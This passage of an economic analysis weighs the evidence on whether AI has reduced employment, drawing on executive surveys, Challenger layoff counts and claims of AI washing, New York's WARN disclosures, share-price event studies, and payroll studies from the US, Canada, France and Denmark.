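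Differences in whether surveys count only cuts caused by AI may explain some of the remaining gap between Gartner's figure and the others. *Firm Data on AI*, the CFO Survey and the Census Bureau all ask specifically about changes that resulted from AI. CIO describes the reductions in Gartner's survey as coming after companies launched automation projects, while OODA Loop describes them as due to automation. Large companies close offices and reorganize departments in most years, whether or not they use AI, so 80% would not be surprising if the executives Gartner surveyed included every recent reduction.

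A survey that counts all companies equally can miss large job losses if the cuts are concentrated in big companies. For example, if nine companies have 100 employees each and a tenth has 9,100, a 5% cut at the tenth alone eliminates 4.6% of all the jobs, but 90% of companies report no cut. *Firm Data on AI* avoids this problem in the US, the UK and Germany by weighting each answer in proportion to the company's employment. Large companies therefore count heavily in those results, and the average effect on jobs was still close to zero.

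The choice of industry probably explains more. Morgan Stanley chose industries where AI is especially useful, and the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also expected most losses in finance and highly skilled services. Job losses of 5% in industries with a tenth of all jobs would reduce total employment by only 0.5%. In every sector except information, at least 92% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey reported no change.

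Surveys also differ in how they treat unfilled vacancies. Suppose 20 people leave a company of 1,000 in a typical year, and it replaces only five of them because AI has taken over some of the work. Its headcount falls by 1.5% without any dismissals. An executive could truthfully report this as a reduction in workforce, slower hiring or no layoffs. Vacancies of this kind made up more than half of the gross job losses in Morgan Stanley's survey. An unfilled vacancy reduces the total number of jobs as much as a dismissal does, but it hurts job seekers, many of them young, rather than existing staff.

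### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Fewer respondents to McKinsey's surveys reported AI-related headcount cuts than had expected them. In the survey conducted from late June to late July 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the following year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% reported that it had done so, and two thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Even so, the share expecting a reduction over the next year rose to 39% in 2026, while 43% expected little or no change and 10% expected an increase.

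Some of the 14% may not have expected to cut anyone, so if the two samples are comparable, at most 14 of every 32 organizations that predicted a reduction made one. The samples aren't identical, however. They include midlevel managers and other employees as well as executives, and many respondents may not know why their employer's headcount changed. McKinsey also weights the answers by each country's share of world output, and 36% of the 2026 respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). That is far more than such organizations' share of all employers.

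In other surveys, executives also expect AI to reduce employment by much more than it has so far. Large companies in the CFO Survey reported that AI had cut their staff by 0.01% in 2025 and expected it to cut 0.7% in 2026. British executives predicted in early 2025 that AI would reduce employment at their companies by 0.8% over three years. By the winter they were predicting 1.4%, although they estimated the effect so far at only 0.14%.

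Executives may be overestimating AI year after year, as Levie's argument would suggest. They may also be right that its effects will grow, since the technology keeps improving and a hiring freeze takes time to shrink a workforce. The surveys so far don't show which explanation is right. But McKinsey's comparison shows that an executive's prediction of job cuts is weak evidence that the cuts will happen within a year. An executive watching competitors might read that 39% of organizations expect to shrink because of AI and conclude that a company with no planned cuts is falling behind, even though most of the previous year's predictions hadn't come true.

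The dates of the surveys also matter, because coding agents and other AI agents spread quickly in 2026. The answers in *Firm Data on AI*, the CFO Survey and Gartner's survey date from around the end of 2025. In McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026, 31% of respondents from large organizations said their employer was deploying software coding agents widely. Two thirds of all respondents still said AI had little or no effect on headcount over the past year.

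*Firm Data on AI* described plans to repeat its survey between May and July 2026 and add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The revised paper that Orrell summarized probably includes those answers. In it, 78% of companies used AI, up from 69%, and executives still reported almost no net effect on employment over the past three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The estimated gain so far totals about 0.6%, twice the earlier estimate of 0.29%, although some of the increase may come from a different mix of countries.

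More than 40% of companies in the revised paper expected AI to change their employment in the next three years, some expecting increases and others decreases. The net effect can therefore be near zero even if some companies add many jobs and others cut many. Nor can we tell from a company's total headcount whether it has replaced some of its programmers or clerks with other staff.

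## Layoff announcements and how investors respond

In the central banks' surveys, most executives said AI had not changed how many people they employed. But in public announcements between January and November 2026, American employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

### How the counts work

These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 20,992 of them to AI (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). The table also draws on the firm's *Challenger Report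 May 2026*, its *Challenger Report* for June (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Some rows show the difference between two running totals.

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts for which employers named AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January–April 2026 | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
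| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI was the leading reason given for announced job cuts each month from March to July. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken it, with about 155,600 cuts so far this year.

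Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total through the same month was about 193,000. The two counts are fairly close, but both rely on company announcements, so their agreement doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

Goldman counts an average of about 5,000 AI-attributed job cuts a month, and Challenger counts about 13,000 a month for 2026. Ordinary job loss is far larger. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reported 181,000 new unemployment claims in one week, the lowest since 1969. Even at that rate, about 784,000 people would file claims in a month. If every AI-attributed cut led to a claim, those cuts would make up less than 2% of the total. Total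 separations are higher still, because they also include people who quit, retire or never claim benefits.

The monthly figures also depend on a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030. Human Resources Director reported that AI was one of the company's reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. This one plan therefore probably accounted for most of November's AI total. Challenger records all of a plan's cuts in the month of the announcement, so a plan to cut 12,000 jobs over four years adds 12,000 to one month's figure instead of 250 to each month's. CME Group (2025) points out that the count doesn't separate immediate layoffs from distant ones, or dismissals from jobs that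 disappear when people leave.

Challenger also doesn't check whether the stated reason is the real one. In its May report, the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. But companies often have several. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs because of weak sales and new software, you can't tell from the count how many it would have cut without the software.

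Counts of AI layoffs can vary greatly depending on how cuts are categorized. By mid-2025, Challenger had recorded about 20,000 cuts that year for "technological updates", a category that includes automation, but only 75 specifically for AI, according to IT Brew's *Worries about AI coming for your job might not be overhyped* (2025). In the first five months of 2026, it recorded 1,353 for technological updates and 87,714 for AI. Some of this growth in AI-attributed cuts may come from relabeling automation as AI, but that explains only a small part of the increase, because the two categories together rose from about 20,000 in half a year to 89,000 in five months.

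The number of jobs cut is more reliable than the reasons given for the cuts. Layoffs.fyi, a separate tracker of technology layoffs, counted 115,430 in the first five months of 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley CEOs increasingly make major sacrifice as AI demand shifts* (2026). Challenger counted 123,653 in the same industry and months.

### The case for AI washing

Many technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic, when demand for online services jumped. Then growth slowed, and central banks raised interest rates, which made investors less willing to wait for distant profits. A company that grew from 5,000 to 8,000 employees in expectation of sales that never came would have had good reason to cut 1,500 jobs even if language models had never existed. The Miami Herald cites a February report by TechCrunch that many large technology companies were crediting AI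 for cuts that came from over-hiring, slowing revenue or ordinary cost control.

Executives have a reason to blame layoffs on AI. If they blame over-hiring, they admit a mistake, and if they blame weak demand, they lead investors to expect lower sales. Blaming AI lets them suggest that the company will produce as much as before with fewer people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies often announce only that they expect AI to cover the work, because "that's what they think investors want to hear."

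The totals are consistent with this kind of relabeling. AI-attributed cuts rose by nearly 88,000 between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from the federal government, which had made huge cuts in early 2025, but cuts outside government also fell by more than a fifth. In technology, financial technology, insurance and consumer products, where companies have prominently blamed AI, total cuts rose by about 51,000. If the AI-attributed layoffs had all been in addition to those companies would have made anyway, that total should have risen by more. But cuts for other reasons might have fallen on their own, so this doesn't prove that companies relabeled layoffs.

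The monthly swings are also hard to explain by changes in what AI can do. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May and 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year, even though the technology improved in between. The number could have fallen because a few large companies finished their reorganizations, or because executives changed their minds about which explanation would be well received.

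Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* offers weaker evidence. In the firm's 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI was not a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Forrester treats this as a contradiction that shows companies use AI as cover for cuts. But an executive who doubts that AI can replace people might still sensibly wait before filling a job, since hiring someone later is easier than dismissing them. The survey also covered business leaders in general, not just those who had announced layoffs they attributed to AI.

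### What employers told New York State

In New York, companies planning a large layoff must notify the state labor department 90 days ahead. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a mandatory checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review (2026).

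Companies were much more willing to name AI in public. Challenger recorded about 82,000 job cuts nationwide that were attributed to AI from the start of 2025 to March 2026, nearly all of them after mid-2025. New York accounted for roughly 5% of all announced cuts in early 2026. If its share of the AI-attributed cuts was the same, it accounted for about 4,000 of them.

Some of those cuts would have been too small to require a notice. As Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, a mass layoff requires one if it affects at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or at least 25 if they are a third of the site's staff. An employer with 1,000 people in one office could therefore dismiss 200 of them without filing. But size can't explain why all 160 companies that did file left the box empty.

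The simplest explanation is that employers exaggerate AI's role when they talk to investors and are more careful on an official form. They may also understate it on the form, because ticking the box could bring questions from regulators, unions and reporters.

Both statements could also be true. A bank might announce that it is cutting 300 jobs because AI will transform its back office. If the system isn't running yet, automation hasn't taken over anyone's work, and the bank's lawyers could reasonably advise against ticking the box. The same applies if the bank is cutting the jobs to pay for AI. The empty boxes are therefore good evidence that few large employers were willing to certify that technology had already displaced their staff, but weaker evidence that AI played no part in the decisions.

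More such records are coming. In September 2026 California passed a law requiring extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Three states now have disclosure rules of this kind, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Another New York bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in August, would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) sets out the case for it. Regular reports would be more useful than a checkbox on a layoff notice because they could also cover companies that shrink without dismissing anyone.

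### Job losses that announcements miss

AI can reduce employment without any announcement. If a company stops replacing clerks who leave, for example, neither Challenger nor Goldman would count the lost jobs.

Goldman's estimates suggest that this omission matters. Lichtenberg reports that, as of June 2026, Goldman's model estimated AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month in the industries it affects, more than twice the monthly average in Goldman's count of announced layoffs. The model relies on comparisons between industries, so its estimate could be too high or too low, but a low count of announced layoffs doesn't mean that AI has had little effect.

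Some announcements describe AI systems that companies already use. ClickUp's founder, Zeb Evans, announced that the software company had laid off 22% of its staff after introducing about 3,000 internal AI agents. The Miami Herald presents ClickUp as an example of AI washing, but replacement is more plausible here than when a company only promises what AI will do next year. Still, the number of agents doesn't show how much of the former employees' work they do.

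The companies citing AI for layoffs have also become more varied. In November they included insurers such as Allstate, and insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts, the most in any month on record. AI is a more plausible reason for cuts at insurers because they process large numbers of standard documents, a task AI does fairly well, and they weren't known for the pandemic hiring spree that explains so many technology layoffs. But an explanation that worked for technology companies may also have spread to other industries.

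### Cutting staff to pay for AI

A company can also cut jobs because it needs the money for AI. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (quoted by Lichtenberg).

A company may lay off a clerk because AI now does the clerk's work, or to free up money to pay for AI. If the AI had cost nothing, only the first clerk would have lost the job. AI is a cause of both layoffs, but only the first shows that AI can do the work. After the second, the remaining staff have to absorb the work or the company does less of it.

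The clearest evidence that companies do this comes from Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026), he describes a study with colleagues of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Some companies began laying people off before they spent heavily on AI, to free up capital. The researchers also found that companies announced AI-related job cuts more often as they announced AI investments more often. Ma considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but both could have become more common over the five years without either causing the other.

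Layoffs save too little to finance the data-center boom. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital investment in 2026. If each of the 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI saved $200,000 a year, the total would be about $28 billion, or less than 3% of that spending. At most, the savings can soften the effect of the spending on the profits and cash flow of the companies building the data centers.

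Companies that only rent AI spend much less on it. Jue Wang calculated a cost of $48 million a year for 20,000 developers, which equals the cost of 240 jobs at $200,000 each, or 1.2% of those developers. The typical large company in the CFO Survey expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, which it could cover by leaving two such jobs unfilled. So the need to pay for AI could explain modest cuts at companies that use it heavily, but it can't explain why a company that rents its AI would dismiss a fifth of its staff.

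Fear of missing out could cause layoffs even if AI does none of the laid-off employees' work. A company might buy AI mainly because its rivals have, then cut jobs to stay within its budget.

### Share prices after an announcement

If executives blame AI for layoffs to please investors, share prices should show whether it works. Researchers test this with an event study, which measures a share's abnormal return. This is its actual return around the announcement minus the return expected from the market's movement. For example, if a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%.

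Ma and colleagues found that the average return after AI-attributed layoff announcements was close to zero. Returns were negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, though some companies did much better, including Block, whose shares jumped. The "more than half" figure adds little to the average, because it would also hold for almost any news that investors ignored. The average is more informative because successful cuts should raise a company's value a lot.

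Suppose a company worth $20 billion cuts 1,000 jobs that cost $200,000 a year each. If nobody needs to do that work anymore, annual profit rises by $200 million before tax and perhaps $160 million after tax. Investors who value the company at ten times its annual profit should add $1.6 billion, or 8%, to its price. If the share price barely moves, investors did not learn of any such gain from the announcement.

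There are several possible reasons. Investors may have already expected the cuts, in which case the share price reflected the gain before the announcement. They may think that severance payments, AI bills and lost work will use up the savings. Or they may take the layoffs as a sign of weak sales, whatever the company says about AI. Companies also tend to announce layoffs alongside their quarterly results, so the share price responds to both.

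### The effect on remaining staff

Ma argues that the muted response reflects hidden costs, above all the effect on employees who fear for their own jobs. The researchers analyzed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and those about job security were the most critical. Employees became much more negative about AI when their company announced layoffs because of it.

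That last result is fairly convincing because it compares sentiment before and after an event. Some of the fall could still come from laid-off employees posting angry reviews, or from other bad news that coincided with the layoffs. Comparing these companies with others that cut as many jobs for other reasons would show how much of the fall was due to AI. The experiment by Merritt and colleagues supports Ma's interpretation, since managers who watched a video about AI displacing workers became less willing to adopt or recommend AI.

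The study also found a strong association between employees' sentiment toward AI and their company's productivity. Ma concludes that hostility to AI lowers productivity, presumably because people who fear a tool use it less or use it badly. But the association could have other causes. Staff at a thriving company have less reason to fear for their jobs, so high productivity may improve their view of AI. A well-run company may train its staff better and also earn more per employee. And if an AI system is poor, employees will dislike it and it will barely raise output, even if nobody fears being replaced.

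Managers' optimism, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors, had no significant relationship with productivity. This is a reason not to judge an AI program by what executives tell investors. The finding doesn't settle whether morale drives productivity, because employees may know more than their managers about how well the software works. A company could test the effect of morale by guaranteeing jobs for a year in a random selection of the departments that use AI, then comparing their output with that of the other departments that use it.

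### Do investors reward the AI explanation?

Whether executives gain by naming AI depends on how investors would have reacted to the same layoffs under another explanation, so an average return near zero doesn't rule out a benefit. Older research suggests that the reaction could have been worse. The economists Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied more than 4,000 job-cut announcements by large American companies between 1970 and 1999. Share prices tended to fall after announcements in the early years, but the reaction became less negative over time. One possible explanation they considered was that more of the cuts were meant to improve efficiency and fewer were responses to falling demand.

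If investors treat the two kinds of layoff differently, the AI explanation can be valuable even when the share price doesn't move. Suppose the $20 billion company would have lost 2% of its value by blaming weak sales. If it blames AI instead and its share price holds, its shareholders are $400 million better off, at least until they see the sales figures. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare layoffs attributed to AI with layoffs of similar size, in the same industry and at about the same time, for which employers gave another reason.

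This could explain why a company names AI once it has decided on layoffs. It is a poor explanation for the layoffs themselves, because a company that cuts nobody doesn't need an excuse. Investors could be driving the cuts only if executives expected to gain more from layoffs than from keeping their staff, and Ma's average gives them little reason to expect that. They may expect it anyway, because a jump in share price like Block's gets far more attention than the many announcements that didn't move share prices. Executives do seem to think investors are interested in how AI affects labor. Lichtenberg reports that the two topics came up together on the third-quarter earnings calls of more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

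## Employment records: whether AI adoption has reduced jobs

Payroll files, tax registers and official labor force surveys count workers regardless of the reasons employers give for hiring or dismissing them, so they avoid AI washing. They also capture jobs that disappear when a company stops replacing people who leave. But they don't record causes, so researchers have to infer AI's effect by comparing workers or companies that AI should have affected with others that it shouldn't have. These comparisons show no large overall loss of jobs so far in the US, Canada or France. But they show a widening employment gap for young Americans in the occupations where AI is most useful, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

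### Comparing exposed jobs with others

In most studies, researchers first score each occupation's "exposure", meaning how much of its work a language model could do or help with. Bookkeeping clerks score high and construction workers low. The researchers then compare how employment or hiring changed in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

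A Statistics Canada study shows how the comparison works. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low exposure fell from 4.0% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3.0%. The change in vulnerable jobs minus the change in the others is

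(3.0 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 4.0) = +0.5 percentage points.

Youth hiring therefore fell less in the vulnerable jobs, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were displacing young workers.

This subtraction isolates AI's effect only if hiring in both kinds of job would have changed equally without AI. There are good reasons to doubt that. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, and some industries depend on borrowing more than others. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Employers can also move much computer-based work abroad, and that is often the work AI does best.

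The measured fall in hiring for coding jobs in Canada depends heavily on the starting date. The hiring rate was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, 2.5% just before ChatGPT's release and 1.9% in 2026, so at least four fifths of the fall came before the release. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said people often mistake such a correction for an effect of AI.

These differences can also hide an effect of AI on jobs. Construction is sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI, so a rise in rates could slow job growth in the comparison group and make any harm to exposed jobs look smaller than it is.

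Exposure also isn't adoption. Two accounting offices get the same score even if only one of them has bought any AI.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known exposure study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers in total. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

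Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no widespread loss of jobs. Other American studies, including one by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, had also found no general decline in exposed occupations.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs, their employment in exposed jobs was short by

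1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the younger workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or computer occupations. They also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. For firms in the data since 2018, the table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

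| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though this finding relies on a measure of how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Controlling for education, however, halves the estimate, and its uncertainty range then includes zero.

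This has two possible explanations. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The two are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. But young people also lost ground in exposed occupations where few workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

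Critics have also questioned the timing. Christian Gärtner, a management professor whom Casilli quotes in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, pointed out that hiring began to drop in late 2022, well before companies could realistically have used generative AI to replace anyone. The longer ADP series partly counters this objection. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because the pandemic hit other jobs harder. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall were a correction that returned it to its earlier level by late 2022. The other 17 came later, when a simple correction of over-hiring should already have ended. Still, other lasting changes, such as remote work, could also have produced a long decline.

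Casilli suspects that the missing young workers have become freelancers, who don't appear on payrolls. That could account for some of them, but the shift to freelance work has been under way for more than a decade. It would need to have sped up after 2022 among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues. Tax records that cover both employees and freelancers could test this. Casilli also notes that Brynjolfsson's business, Workhelix, sells a similar task-based method of measuring AI's impact.

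A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% range from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage for exposed jobs. Over the same period, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The change for young workers at the ADP firms is clear, but it may have been much milder elsewhere.

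The best evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over. In occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Remote work or interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Casilli objects that conversations are only loosely linked to occupations, since someone who asks a chatbot for a translation isn't necessarily a translator.

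### Jobs that companies never fill

Leaving vacancies unfilled can shrink a workforce considerably within a few years without adding to layoff counts. Suppose a company has 100 junior employees, 30% of whom leave or are promoted each year, and it normally hires 30 to replace them. If it hires only 24 a year, it will have 94 juniors after one year, 90 after two and 87 after three, a 13% reduction.

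The gap in the ADP data opened because hiring rates fell further in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Since 2022, the share of young workers who leave or lose their jobs has fallen, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others. If companies had been replacing existing staff with AI, that share should have risen. Base pay changed little, which suggests that employers adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than paying them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

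A general hiring slowdown could also produce a gap like this, even if AI had no effect. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze keeps new graduates out. Many young people in less exposed jobs started at 18 and already had jobs when hiring slowed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

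Job advertisements give an earlier but unsteady signal. The gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from 40% in July 2026 to 29% in September, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report by a workforce data company. AI didn't become less capable over those two months, so much of the change must have had other causes. Employers also don't fill every job they advertise, and generative AI makes it easier to post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

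### Official data from Canada and France

Statistics Canada's study used labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, which include both dismissals and resignations, even among young workers and in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Mehdi thinks AI is changing how people work but "may not be eliminating entire jobs right now." An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI.

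Canada's youth job market has nonetheless been poor. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds passed 20% by mid-2026 and that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers. Few teenagers work as programmers or accountants, so AI is probably not the main cause. Mehdi points to American tariffs, rapid population growth and changes in immigration.

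The Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. Since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups have lost or left jobs at about the same rate. The central bank's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so the two Canadian results don't necessarily conflict, and some of the trouble the bank found can't have come from generative AI.

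French records show less hiring of young people alongside stable total employment. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, found that young people's permanent hires had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, and that fewer contracts had ended. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

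Remote work also complicates the French result. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and notes that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate. Companies that struggle to train beginners remotely may hire fewer of them in the same jobs that score high on AI exposure. American researchers disagree about how much remote work matters. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

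Output data can help distinguish the effect of AI on jobs from that of weak demand. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), observed that employment in computer programming had fallen over the past two years in both France and the US while the industry's value added kept rising. If customers had stopped buying software, value added should have fallen too. But companies that had hired too many programmers could also cut staff without producing less, so rising output doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

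### Companies that adopted AI

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't is a more direct way to test whether adoption reduces jobs than using exposure scores, so these studies deserve more weight. However, they have to identify which companies adopted AI, and their methods for doing so are quite different.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified firms adopting generative AI by their job advertisements for "AI integrators", who put the technology to use in a business. Their data covered 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, according to AI World. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline in junior employment came mostly from slower hiring rather than more layoffs. The effect was largest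 in wholesale and retail trade, which makes over-hiring by technology companies a less likely explanation.

The speed of the change is harder to explain, because the first quarter of 2023 began about a month after ChatGPT's release and few companies could have rebuilt their junior jobs around it that quickly. Some may have held back on hiring in anticipation. Others may have cut junior hiring because of higher interest rates and happened to be the kind of company that later advertised for AI specialists. The method also counts companies as non-adopters if they bought AI subscriptions for their staff without advertising for a specialist, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

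In France, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that reported intensive AI use and other companies. This is compatible with the American result, because a company can hire fewer juniors and keep its total workforce steady by adding or retaining senior staff. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of adopting firms reported no change in employment. Like the central banks' surveys of executives, that figure relies on what companies reported, so it has the same weaknesses.

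The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Denmark's unusually complete employment registers to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The surveys asked whether workers used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. The results, published in 2025, showed no significant effect on earnings or hours worked, and the estimates ruled out average effects above 1%. This is among the most precise evidence available, but the surveys ended in 2024, before coding agents spread.

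| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, US | Firms advertising for AI integrators | Fewer juniors, more senior staff |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Firms reporting intensive AI use | No significant difference in total employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workers using chatbots, and employers encouraging it | No significant change in earnings or hours |

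The adopters in these studies didn't clearly cut their total staff. Those in the American study hired fewer beginners while their senior staff grew. Euro-area manufacturers and service companies that use AI intensively tend to expect faster job growth than others, according to the Banque de France (2026).

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so these findings don't prove that adoption is harmless to jobs. Statistics Canada (2026) linked the higher productivity of Canadian adopters to their investments in innovation and wider digital change. Companies making such investments may have been growing anyway, and that growth could hide job losses from AI.

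Adopters can also take business from companies that haven't adopted AI. Suppose two rivals have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 105 employees, while the other shrinks to 95. The adopter now has 10 more employees than its rival, although total employment in the industry hasn't changed. If the adopter had instead stayed at 100 while its rival fell to 90, the gap would still be 10, but the industry would have lost 10 jobs.

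Revelio Labs warns that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. If a company stops hiring in 2024 because it expects to install an AI system in 2025, a study that compares its staff before and after the installation will use the smaller 2024 workforce as its baseline and miss some or all of the cut. Exposure studies can detect changes in hiring whether or not the company has installed the system.

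### What size of effect the records can detect

Even a large change among young workers barely moves total employment. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. To keep pace with their peers, their employment there would have had to end up 21 percentage points of its 2022 level higher. That comes to at most

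0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 1.2%

of all the jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. The national figure is probably smaller, because the sample has too many exposed occupations.

Moderate job losses among older workers could also be undetectable in these records. For people aged 35 to 40, the estimated difference in growth between the most and least exposed occupations is almost exactly zero, but the 95% range runs from about 6 points worse to 6 points better. AI could therefore have removed one in twenty of their jobs in the most exposed occupations without it being detectable in these data. For 22- to 25-year-olds, a gap is statistically distinguishable from zero only if it exceeds about 7 points, or about 10 points after adjusting for education.

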